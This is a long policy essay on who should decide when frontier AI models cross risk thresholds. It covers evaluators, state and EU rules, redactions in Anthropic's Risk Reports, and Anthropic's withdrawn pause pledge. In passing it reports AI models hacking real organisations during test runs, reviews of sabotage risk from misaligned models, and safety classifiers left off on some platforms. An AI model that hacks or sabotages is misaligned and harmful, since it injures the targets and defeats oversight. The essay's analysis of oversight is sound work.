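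METR has usually relied on donations and declined payment from developers for its evaluations, so it is in a better position than a commercial auditor. It still depends on developers for access and for approval of what it publishes, as it did in its work on GPT-5.6 Sol and on Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic has begun to seek outside reviews of its Risk Reports, a practice Karnofsky considers promising but experimental. OpenAI's new agreement with Apollo limits redactions, which gives Apollo more power to publish, but OpenAI still decides whether a threshold has been crossed.

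Governments can offer evaluators steadier funding, though not always independence. Britain's institute has built up technical skill, but it tests models before release only if their developers consent. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what the British institute gets. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the centre has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems.

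The American centre is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, but according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff now report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and influence. Both could happen, and a better-funded centre that cannot publish unwelcome findings would still be a poor choice to decide whether a threshold has been crossed.

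The rules for American government testing are also hard to inspect. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to develop a framework under which developers may give the government access to their models before release. The White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using the framework as a licensing system.

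The European Union's AI Office is the only candidate with a strong legal claim both to get access to a model and to have its decision take effect. It is part of the European Commission, which can demand access to a powerful general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, restrict its availability in the European market or withdraw it, and fine the developer. These powers took effect only in August 2026, so there is little record of how the office uses them.

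Even in Europe, developers still make much of the decision themselves. The Commission can decide that a model poses systemic risk, which brings legal duties, and the law presumes such risk above a set amount of training computation. But under the code of practice that accompanies the law, each developer defines its own levels of risk and decides which are acceptable. The AI Office can challenge those choices, so its role is more like that of a regulator reviewing a fishery council's catch limit than that of a committee setting the maximum beforehand.

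### Audits of compliance and decisions about crossings

Most new American rules create a role for auditors, but an auditor might not be the one who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose the school hires someone to audit its heat rule. The auditor could check that the nurse wrote down a temperature at noon every day and that practice moved indoors whenever she wrote 35 or more. Or the auditor could bring a second thermometer, and only this kind of audit would reveal that the nurse reads hers in a shady corner.

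Illinois is the first state to require compliance audits. Starting in 2028, its law, SB 315, will require developers to have annual independent audits of their compliance with the state's safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both took part in negotiations over the law. A compliance audit can catch a developer that skips a promised test. But if the developer's framework lets the developer interpret the test, the auditor could disagree with the developer's conclusion and still confirm that it followed the framework.

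California has begun to build a supply of qualified assessors. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) summarises two recently signed laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations that can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Both laws address who may assess a model, which has to be settled before anyone can require an assessment.

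On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would go much further. The state would set baseline safety standards, and developers would have to undergo independent testing throughout training and deployment. California could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its successors. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations starting in January. They are not yet law, but they would bring the state much closer to having outsiders make binding decisions about whether a threshold has been crossed.

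The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of six technology companies signed in September, calls for an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee. In *United States*, Tam groups the accord with the administration's voluntary, industry-led safeguards. A company that signed it could therefore receive a critical audit and carry on without breaking any law. Two weeks before the accord, a coalition of advocacy groups urged the Senate, in a letter published by ARI (2026), to make independent audits compulsory and have the government set the standards.

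Several proposals in Congress would do so, but they would put different people in charge. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have the Commerce Department license verification organisations and require each very large developer to retain one, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The verifier would assess whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards achieve an acceptable level of catastrophic risk, which is a broader question than compliance. But if the developer chooses and pays its verifier, the arrangement will resemble the one that failed in Gujarat, unless the department checks the verifiers' work.

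The original bill would also have stopped states from adding substantive duties on outside audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a revision that would preserve stronger state laws and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, so an assessment could lead to a binding order. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that her Republican co-author had not yet agreed to the changes.

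The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would instead have the National Security Agency (NSA) decide. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would give the NSA access to a model and its test results before release, and the agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing the model. But they could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline, so the NSA's finding would bind only if the agency had enough staff to finish on time.

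Another federal proposal from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have government agencies and national laboratories publish a common scale of AI hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The proposal bases the scale on two older trigger regimes, the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels used in laboratories.

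Teams of federal examiners would then work inside the leading AI companies, as examiners do at large banks and inspectors do at nuclear plants. They would have full access to models and facilities, and would test whether the safeguards match each model's risk. Among the American proposals, this is one of the clearest attempts to stop developers from setting the threshold themselves and deciding whether it has been crossed. The proposal is less detailed about what happens after a threshold is crossed. It would make companies liable for concealing serious risks in defence work, but it does not specify whether examiners could halt a release or a training run.

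On-site examiners can still miss problems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had resident inspectors at Davis-Besse while acid was eating through the reactor's lid. They had access, public funding and legal backing, but did not recognise the signs. The commission also limits how long an inspector may stay at one plant, because people who work beside a company's staff for years can start to adopt its views. An AI examiner would face the same risk, along with the temptation of a much better-paid job at the company being examined.

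### Whether outsiders have the skill

The strongest practical objection to letting outsiders decide is that only developers know enough to judge their models. They have the computing power, the unreleased versions and the people who know how to draw out a model's abilities. Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, but the government's own testing centre is tiny. Brundage and colleagues (2026) conclude that outsiders lack reliable ways to check leading developers' safety claims.

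Evaluators are scarce, and developers make the shortage worse by hiring from the same small group of experts. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) advises California on how to carry out its 2025 law on frontier AI. The law relies on developers to design their own risk management, while government bodies check their claims. The report calls for a stronger system of evaluators to make these checks possible. By the time it appeared, one of its contributors had moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

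In 2019 the acting head of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to end delegation altogether. An AI regulator that tried to repeat all of a developer's tests would face a similar shortage of staff and money, although it would have far fewer products to examine.

Whoever decides that a threshold has been crossed doesn't have to repeat all the work. A fishery committee usually reviews an assessment that other scientists have prepared. It needs to understand the method, see the data and be able to send the assessment back if it is inadequate. In AI, the developer's staff could run most tests while outsiders chose the test plan in advance, watched some of the runs and decided what the results meant. Fixing the plan beforehand would stop a developer from repeating a test until it got the result it wanted.

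The developer's greater access is even less of an obstacle, because the developer largely chooses how much access outsiders get. Boeing knew more about MCAS than the FAA did, partly because it did not share what it knew. A law or contract can require a developer to give an outside team the same systems and documents that its own risk assessors use. Outsiders can protect whatever needs to stay secret, just as the independent boards that monitor clinical trials protect unpublished results.

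A reviewer who sees only what the developer prepares may miss a change like the one Boeing made to MCAS, so the outside team needs enough skill to run surprise tests of its own. An outside body that decides whether a threshold has been crossed may also be too cautious. It would be blamed for a catastrophe but get little blame for the benefits lost by delaying a model, so it might demand more proof than the risk warrants. A published standard of evidence and a right of appeal would help, provided the safeguards stayed in place during the appeal.

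A developer could adopt much of this before any law requires it. Its safety framework could specify that a model counts as having crossed a threshold unless a named outside group agrees that it has not. The company would still run the tests and design the safeguards, but it would no longer make the final decision about whether a model had crossed a threshold, which is where its interests are most likely to affect its judgement. OpenAI already has agreements with four assessors and has a framework to rewrite, so it could add such a clause now. It could also remove the clause later, unless someone outside the company had the power to enforce it.

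## Confidential decisions and published indicators

When outsiders decide whether a threshold has been crossed, the public has to trust them unless it can see enough to check their work. A trigger rule has four parts that can be published or kept secret: the threshold, the evidence, the determination and the response. At the school, parents can read the 35°C limit on the noticeboard and see whether the pitch is empty, but they may not know the temperature reading or what the nurse concluded from it.

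| Regime | Threshold | Evidence | Determination | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital ratios (US) | Public | Public, in quarterly filings | Anyone can work it out | In published law, and formal orders are public |
| Bank examination ratings (US) | Public but broad criteria | Secret | Secret | Often secret |
| Clinical trials | Fixed in advance, often in a published plan | Secret until the trial ends | Secret while the trial continues | Public if the trial stops early |
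| AI safety frameworks | Public but open to interpretation | The developer chooses what to publish | Usually public | Public on paper, hard to check |

### Indicators that anyone can recompute

Outsiders can check a trigger if someone other than the party it binds publishes the indicator, as an index company does for the S&P 500, or if they can recompute the indicator from published figures. American banks file quarterly accounts with regulators, who put them online. If a bank reports $15 billion in capital and $200 billion in risk-weighted assets, any reader can work out that its ratio is 7.5%, below the 8% minimum. The figures come from the bank, but auditors and examiners check them.

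Published evidence also lets readers find faults in the indicator itself. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank in California met its capital requirements. But the capital ratio excluded about $15 billion in unrealised bond losses, which the bank disclosed in its accounts. Its equity was only $16 billion. The following March, depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day and the bank failed.

American examiners also give each bank a confidential rating from 1 (strongest) to 5, based on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The bank learns its rating but may not disclose it. Publishing a bad rating could start a run on a bank that might otherwise recover, and managers may speak more openly to examiners in private.

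Supervisors lowered Silicon Valley Bank's management rating in the summer of 2022, which limited its expansion. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The public learned of both only afterwards. This secrecy prevented outsiders from asking why the warnings had gone unanswered, though it didn't cause the failure.

Regulators keep bank ratings secret mainly because publishing a bad one can bring down the bank. That reason is weak for AI, because announcing that a model has crossed a threshold doesn't make the model more dangerous. Thieves might learn from the announcement which weights are worth stealing, but developers already advertise their most capable models.

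### Why AI evidence is harder to publish

Outsiders can test a model once it is released, but they usually can't repeat the tests that matter most for a threshold. A detailed account of a biology or hacking test could show an attacker where the model helps. Publishing the questions can also ruin the test, because later models may be trained on them. Other evidence would reveal a developer's training methods to its competitors.

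Models that a developer uses only internally are the hardest to check. Anthropic does not plan to release one such model, called Model 2. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could replace Anthropic's own researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Nobody outside Anthropic can try the model to check whether that score fairly summarizes its abilities.

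Outside reviewers rely on a model's public use as evidence. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. METR would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers of a model used only internally have no such record, so they need more access to the developer's evidence.

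### The monitoring board of a clinical trial

Medicine has a trigger regime that works well with confidential evidence. Many large trials have a data monitoring board, a small group of doctors and statisticians who see the results while the trial is running. The sponsor, often a drug company, does not see these interim results.

1. Before the results come in, the sponsor and the board agree when the board will look at them and what would justify stopping early.
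2. A statistician outside the sponsor's trial team compares the treatment groups and reports to the board.
3. The board discusses the comparison in private.
4. The board recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial.

If doctors knew that a new drug was slightly ahead, they might refuse to give patients the alternative, and the trial could collapse before anyone knew whether the lead was real. The board's recommendation to continue reveals very little, because it would usually be the same whether the drug was slightly ahead or slightly behind.

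The board needs a stopping boundary because repeated looks give chance more opportunities to mislead it. The usual statistical standard wrongly finds a difference 5% of the time when the drug does nothing. If the board applied that standard at each of five looks, it would find a false difference about 14% of the time. In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that is very strict at first and relaxes as results accumulate. For five equally spaced looks, it keeps the overall error at 5%:

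boundary at look k = 2.04 × √(5/k)

The board compares this with z, the difference between the groups divided by its standard error. Suppose a trial will enrol 1,000 patients, half of them on the new drug. At each look, 20% of patients on the standard treatment have died, compared with 12% on the new drug.

| Look | Patients so far | Deaths, standard and new | z | Boundary | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
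| 1 | 200 | 20 and 12 | 1.54 | 4.56 | Continue |
| 2 | 400 | 40 and 24 | 2.18 | 3.23 | Continue |
| 3 | 600 | 60 and 36 | 2.67 | 2.63 | Stop |

At the second look, z already exceeds 1.96, the usual threshold for a single test, but the board lets the trial continue. By the third look, the trial has data from enough patients for the same gap to cross the boundary.

Boards often accept weaker evidence for stopping a trial because of harm than for declaring success. In May 2002 the board of an American hormone therapy trial with 16,608 women recommended stopping it about three years early. The evidence of breast cancer harm had crossed a boundary set in advance, and the risks outweighed the benefits overall. The investigators published the results in July. AI evaluators would need a similar harm boundary, since O'Brien and Fleming's strict early boundary prevents false alarms but slows the response.

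A board can also correct a sponsor's public claims when people without access to the confidential data could not. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine was 79% effective in an American trial. The monitoring board, which had seen newer data, told the company and federal health officials it was concerned that the figure might be based on outdated information. The officials made the concern public within a day, and the company soon published a revised figure of 76%.

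Several conditions make this secrecy acceptable. The board's members have no financial stake in the result, and the sponsor doesn't choose what evidence they see. They count outcomes such as deaths and apply a boundary written before they saw the data. Their recommendation is usually only advice, but sponsors nearly always follow it because regulators and ethics committees would question a refusal. The secrecy is also temporary. Regulators see the full data before approving a drug, and the investigators normally publish the results.

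In clinical trials, the party most tempted to act on the evidence does not see it, whereas AI developers see all of their own evidence and decide how much of it to share.

### Redactions in Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports are the most developed attempt by an AI company to publish a determination while withholding some of the evidence. Under its current policy, Anthropic may redact material to meet legal obligations, to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, or for other reasons. It discloses that each redaction exists and tries to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the full report.

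METR has reviewed some of these redactions. Anthropic (2025) gave METR all the hidden text in a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, and METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance. In the later report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage, Anthropic had removed five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought that publishing them would have had downsides for Anthropic and that the public wouldn't have learned much more about the risk, but that part of one passage could have been published with little downside.

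But a review of redactions covers only text that the company wrote and then removed. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, and some answers changed METR's assessment. For example, METR learned that an automated search for bad incentives in the model's training had failed to run on 4% of the training environments. Anthropic's staff had done a basic manual check of those environments, which reassured METR somewhat. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included each of these facts in the report.

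Anthropic redacted an appendix from its first Risk Report, in February 2026, but METR's main criticism of the section on automated research was that the evidence was weak. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to determine that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an answer from someone who thought the chance was 40% would have counted as evidence that the model was below the threshold.

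Five employees initially gave less reassuring answers. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them strongly, though it had only summaries of the conversations. Following up only on the less reassuring answers introduces bias, as it would if a drug company re-interviewed only the patients who reported side effects.

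METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and the model's months of public use. It considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. If Anthropic had published only its conclusion, readers would not have known that a sound conclusion rested on weak evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review but let it appear without redactions. METR wants future agreements to drop the veto.

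Anthropic redacted one incident entirely from its next report, in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). It had asked its Mythos 5 model to compare the draft with internal records, and it published the review. The review rated the redacted incident among the most informative about model alignment and concluded that Anthropic could have published a less detailed account of it. A company's own model is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer, but without this review readers would have had little idea how much the redaction mattered.

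The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not. Anthropic's policy requires a review only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model the company has concluded is past its AI research threshold. Williams and Freund call these conditions narrow. The conditions also leave out the case where a review would be most useful, because a company that wrongly concludes its model is below the threshold doesn't have to show anyone the evidence.

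The same report disclosed that outsiders had also been wrong about the response. In May 2025 Anthropic had announced classifiers to block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on its models. Those contractors generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". The threshold, the determination and the promised safeguards had all been public, yet nobody outside the company could tell that the safeguards were not running on some platforms.

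Sharing raw evidence with a reviewer can expose mistakes before the reviewer reads it. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had hacked real organisations. A letter from Rep. Casar's office lists several questions that the company had not fully answered, including whether these were the only incidents. While gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that its search had missed, and they contained a fourth incident.

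### Confidential filings in California and the European Union

California's disclosure rules differ for models that developers release and models they use internally. Before releasing a model, large developers must publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of any outside evaluators, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. For models they use internally, they send summaries of their risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. California Legislature's *SB 53* makes these filings confidential and exempts them from the state's public records law.

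The law relies on government bodies to check developers' claims, but a summary gives them little to check. Officials can see what the developer concluded but can't recompute the result. They could still notice that a developer's private assessment contradicts its public statements, or that its view of a model has changed since the last filing. Starting in January 2027, the office must also publish a yearly report on serious safety incidents, but only with anonymised and aggregated information, according to the California Legislature. The public could learn how many incidents the office had reviewed, but not which companies were responsible.

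The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the European Union's greater reliance on disclosure to regulators. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer gives the AI Office a report on each of its most powerful models, explaining why it considers the risk acceptable. The office should normally receive the report without redactions, while the public may get only a summary. Because the office can also demand access to the model, it could repeat a test instead of relying on the developer's account. However, the duty to report starts when a developer puts a model on the European market, so it is less clear how this duty applies to something like Model 2.

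Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly contain the information that both sets of filings require. Much of what other companies may file confidentially is therefore safe enough for Anthropic to publish.

### Publishing the determination and its reasons

Under one proposal that combines these approaches, an independent body would hold the evidence, and the public would see each determination and the reasons for it. A notice could give the version of the threshold that the body applied, who ran the tests, how many attempts they made, the range of results and any disagreement among the reviewers. It would leave out test questions, laboratory protocols and details of the model's design. Results can be public even when the work is sensitive. For example, the researchers who ran the trial with 153 novices published success rates for steps in making a virus.

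Published reasons would let other experts contribute. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed Anthropic's biological and chemical risk determination for Claude Mythos 5.1, found that the newest automated test for the company's higher weapons threshold dated from May 2026. It urged Anthropic to develop new tests with outside groups and to commission independent risk assessments. MCNAIR could make this criticism because Anthropic describes its tests publicly.

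Comparing AI with clinical trials shows what the proposal would still lack.

| Support condition | Clinical trial | AI at present |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence reaches the board directly | An outside statistician prepares it | The developer selects and often summarises it |
| The outcome is countable | Deaths or cases of disease | Often a judgement about what a model could do |
| The boundary stays fixed | The board has it in writing beforehand | The developer can reword it |
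| The reviewers are independent | Members have no stake in the result | Some are, but the developer controls their access |
| The secrecy ends | Regulators see everything and results appear | Evidence may stay secret indefinitely |

Keeping the boundary fixed is especially important. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, but now covers those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic believes its models may give such groups significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. thezvi accepts that substituting for experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes to a weapon. An independent body could apply both wordings for a time and publish both results, so readers could tell whether a different result came from a change in the model or in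 the definition.

The body could copy the trial's secrecy more closely by writing its own test questions and never showing them to the developer, so that the developer couldn't train its models on them. The body would also have to publish its determinations on a fixed schedule, including those that find no crossing. If it published only crossings, a developer could delay each notice by disputing it, and the public would wrongly assume in the meantime that no crossing had been found.

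Disclosure eventually provides a check on a trial board, but that check won't always be available for AI because some biological evidence may never be safe to publish. The body could keep a complete sealed record. A second group of experts would sample it each year, and investigators would open it after a serious incident. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve published much of its confidential record on the bank within two months. A sealed record wouldn't prevent a bad determination, but reviewers would know that someone might later compare their published reasons with the evidence.

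Developers have a more reasonable objection to notices about internal models, because rivals could use them to learn how far ahead a developer is. The body could give regulators the notice immediately and delay the public version for a fixed period, such as 60 days. A longer delay would better protect the developer's lead, but the company might already be using a stronger model by the time the public learned of a crossing.

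## Competition between developers and the lack of an enforcer

The rivalry that leads developers to hide how far ahead they are also puts a company that honours a trigger at a disadvantage, because it can stop at the threshold but can't make its competitors stop. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop anyway, and in February 2026 it withdrew the promise.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

In its first policy, Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever their capabilities exceeded what its existing safeguards could handle. It also excluded other companies' language models when judging the risk from its own, so that one company's recklessness could not excuse another's. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement on the British government's proposals, calls the pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy and stresses that the company was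 acting unilaterally.

Anthropic's policy always had an escape clause, and Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, show how it widened. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent. From the second version, in 2024, it applied if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned in version 2.2 that its own contribution to the risk would be small in that case, so it might lower its requirements. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. This clause was in a footnote, while the first sentence of the summary still described a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

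| Version | If safeguards aren't ready | Exception for rivals' behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause scaling or delay release | Extreme emergency |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Use interim measures or, if they fall short, withdraw the model or delete its weights. Pause training of equally capable models until security is adequate | A rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards and poses a serious risk |
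| 3.0, February 2026 | No general duty to pause | None needed |

In 2026 Anthropic amended its policy instead of using the escape clause. The company concedes in its current policy that the situation it fears, in which it stops while careless rivals carry on, "has not yet arisen". Its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and even a narrow escape clause offers little protection if the company can rewrite the whole rule.

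The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that can automate AI research, the policy recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the model. Anthropic itself promises to research ambitious security measures, keep central records of its AI development, test its models' behaviour systematically, and produce Risk Reports with outside review.

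Some promises to delay remain, but only for models past that automated-research threshold, and they depend on what rivals do.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.
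- If one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

If Anthropic is five months ahead and needs four months to finish its safeguards, the first promise works. If it needs nine months, its lead and its duty to wait both end before the safeguards are finished. The second promise fails if even one competitor is careless, or is careful but can't prove it.

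Anthropic had updated the policy four more times by July 2026, and none of the updates restored the general pause. In version 3.1, Anthropic stated explicitly that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Versions 3.3 and 3.4 revised capability thresholds.

### The argument against stopping alone

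Anthropic's case for the change has five steps.

1. The danger to society comes from all developers together, so a company should judge a pause by its effect on the total.
2. If one developer stops alone, the others carry on and take the lead.
3. Those others have weaker protections.
4. The developer that stopped loses its ability to do safety research and to influence the industry.
5. Stopping alone could therefore leave the world less safe.

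The second step depends on how long the pause lasts. A developer with a six-month lead can pause for two months and still be ahead. Continuing to train can also lose the lead, because someone may steal the weights of a model that the developer can't protect. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers is not currently possible.

The third step may be true of Anthropic's rivals, but if five companies each continue because they believe the other four are less careful, at least four are wrong.

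Even if every step of the argument holds, the conclusion depends on the size of effects that nobody has measured. Suppose a careless developer working alone would create a 10% chance of catastrophe. A careful competitor adds 2 percentage points of risk, but its research and the example it sets cut the careless developer's share to 7%. The total is then about 9%, so the careful developer should continue. If its presence instead makes the careless developer rush, raising that developer's share to 12%, the total is about 14% and the careful developer should stop.

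Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never one of his main aims for these policies. He wanted them to push companies into building safeguards, to try out practices that laws could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He thinks the old policy was good at getting safeguards built when the target was ambitious but achievable, as with Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks. The next level would have required protection from state-backed hackers, perhaps within two years. He saw no plausible way to meet that requirement without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down about as much.

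He also doubts that one company pausing alone would alert anyone. He expects that a company that stopped before it could prove the danger would look alarmist, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He might favour pausing alone in some circumstances, but he has little confidence that he could define them well in advance. That doubt is an objection to trigger rules in general. Stock exchanges and fisheries also wrote rules that turned out badly, but they needed a regulator's approval to change them.

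### Two games with one different number

Whether developers keep a promise to stop when they are competing depends partly on what each gains by breaking it. Suppose two developers have promised to stop at the same threshold, and both reach it. If both stop, each gets a payoff of 4. If both continue, each gets 1, because they race with poor safeguards. If only one stops, it gets 0.

In a prisoner's dilemma, continuing alone pays 5. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

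| | B honours the trigger | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A honours the trigger | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A continues | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by continuing whatever B does, because continuing gets A 5 rather than 4 if B stops, and 1 rather than 0 if B continues. B faces the same choice, so both continue and get 1, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both stopped.

In an assurance game, continuing alone pays only 3, perhaps because the developer fears its own unsafe model more than it values the lead.

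| | B honours the trigger | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A honours the trigger | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A continues | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A wants to stop if B stops, and to continue if B continues. If q is the chance that B will honour the trigger, A's expected payoff is 4q from stopping and 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q, from continuing. Stopping is better for A when q is above 50%.

Assurance is therefore enough in the second game, because both developers will stop willingly if inspectors can show each that the other has stopped. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would learn only that it can now get a payoff of 5 by continuing.

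An enforcer can solve both. Suppose it imposes a fine of 2 units on any developer that continues. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that continues alone now gets 3 instead of 5, and developers that continue together each get −1 instead of 1, so each does better by stopping whatever the other does. Any fine above 1 would work if the enforcer caught every breach. If it catches only half, the fine has to be above 2. The fine also has to apply to both developers. If the enforcer can fine only A, then A stops and gets 0 while B continues and gets 5.

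Repeated interaction between developers can partly replace an enforcer. If each developer honours the trigger only until the other breaks it, stopping is in each one's interest even in the prisoner's dilemma, as long as the chance of another similar round is above 25%. But this doesn't deter a developer that expects one breach to win it a permanent lead, because it doesn't expect another such round.

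Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors makes sense in an assurance game. The promise would be hard to believe if developers were in a prisoner's dilemma, because Anthropic would then gain most by continuing after the others had stopped.

Karnofsky rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the present. He thinks that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, so they wouldn't match restraint by Anthropic or anyone else. Gaining from a rival's pause is consistent with the first table, so his point is probably that these companies don't want a joint pause at all. If a company expects to gain more from a race than from everyone stopping, it won't stop even with proof that the others have. It also won't voluntarily accept enforcement, so only a government with power over it could make it stop.

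OpenAI paused some of its training later in 2026 without waiting for its rivals, so his view doesn't settle what companies will do.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Much of the criticism in February was about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, although he thinks it was right to admit this early instead of waiting until a model reached the threshold. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He considers the old policy unworkable and agrees with dropping it, but thinks people who break promises should still answer for it.

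Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to promote voluntary rules when governments were more open to binding ones. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepted that the policy had played some role in recruitment, and that much of the 2023 text and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were, which he called poor judgement. But he saw the voluntary commitments as a way to make regulation more likely, and asked how they had harmed its prospects.

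Anthropic had reserved the right to revise the policy, so dropping the pause didn't violate the policy's wording. But few readers of the first version would have guessed that the company could drop the pause without the emergency described in the escape clause, especially after it had singled out the pause to the British government. I think the critics are right that Anthropic broke a promise in the ordinary sense.

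Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but came to a more favourable view. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also value the new reports and note that the company kept all its existing safeguards. Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because reporting high risk will cause less alarm than breaking a commitment to pause would have. They add that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, and that its own argument implies it must campaign harder for regulation.

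Chris Painter of METR warned that without a threshold that can halt development, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

The change also affects the next agreement. In the assurance game, a developer stops only if it thinks the other will probably stop too. When a well-known promise lapses before anyone tests it, developers become less confident that any company will stop, including those that would have kept their word. More participants make the problem worse. If a developer has four rivals and thinks each has an independent 80% chance of stopping, the chance that all four stop is only 41%.

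### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 faced a similar problem with chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. A country that stayed out would still benefit from the ozone that others protected, and it could attract the factories that members were closing.

The treaty removed much of this advantage by restricting trade with countries outside it. Members had to stop importing CFCs from those countries, and later also had to stop exporting CFCs to them and importing certain products containing CFCs from them. A country outside the treaty could avoid these restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

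Suppose a country saves 2 units by staying out of the treaty but would lose 5 if all its trade with members in these goods ended. If members account for 20% of its trade in these goods, it loses only 1 by staying out, so it doesn't join. If they account for 60%, it loses 3, so it joins. The country is better off joining once the members' share passes 40%, and each country that joins increases the loss for those still outside. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that trade measures changed the treaty in this way from a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which countries want to join once enough others have.

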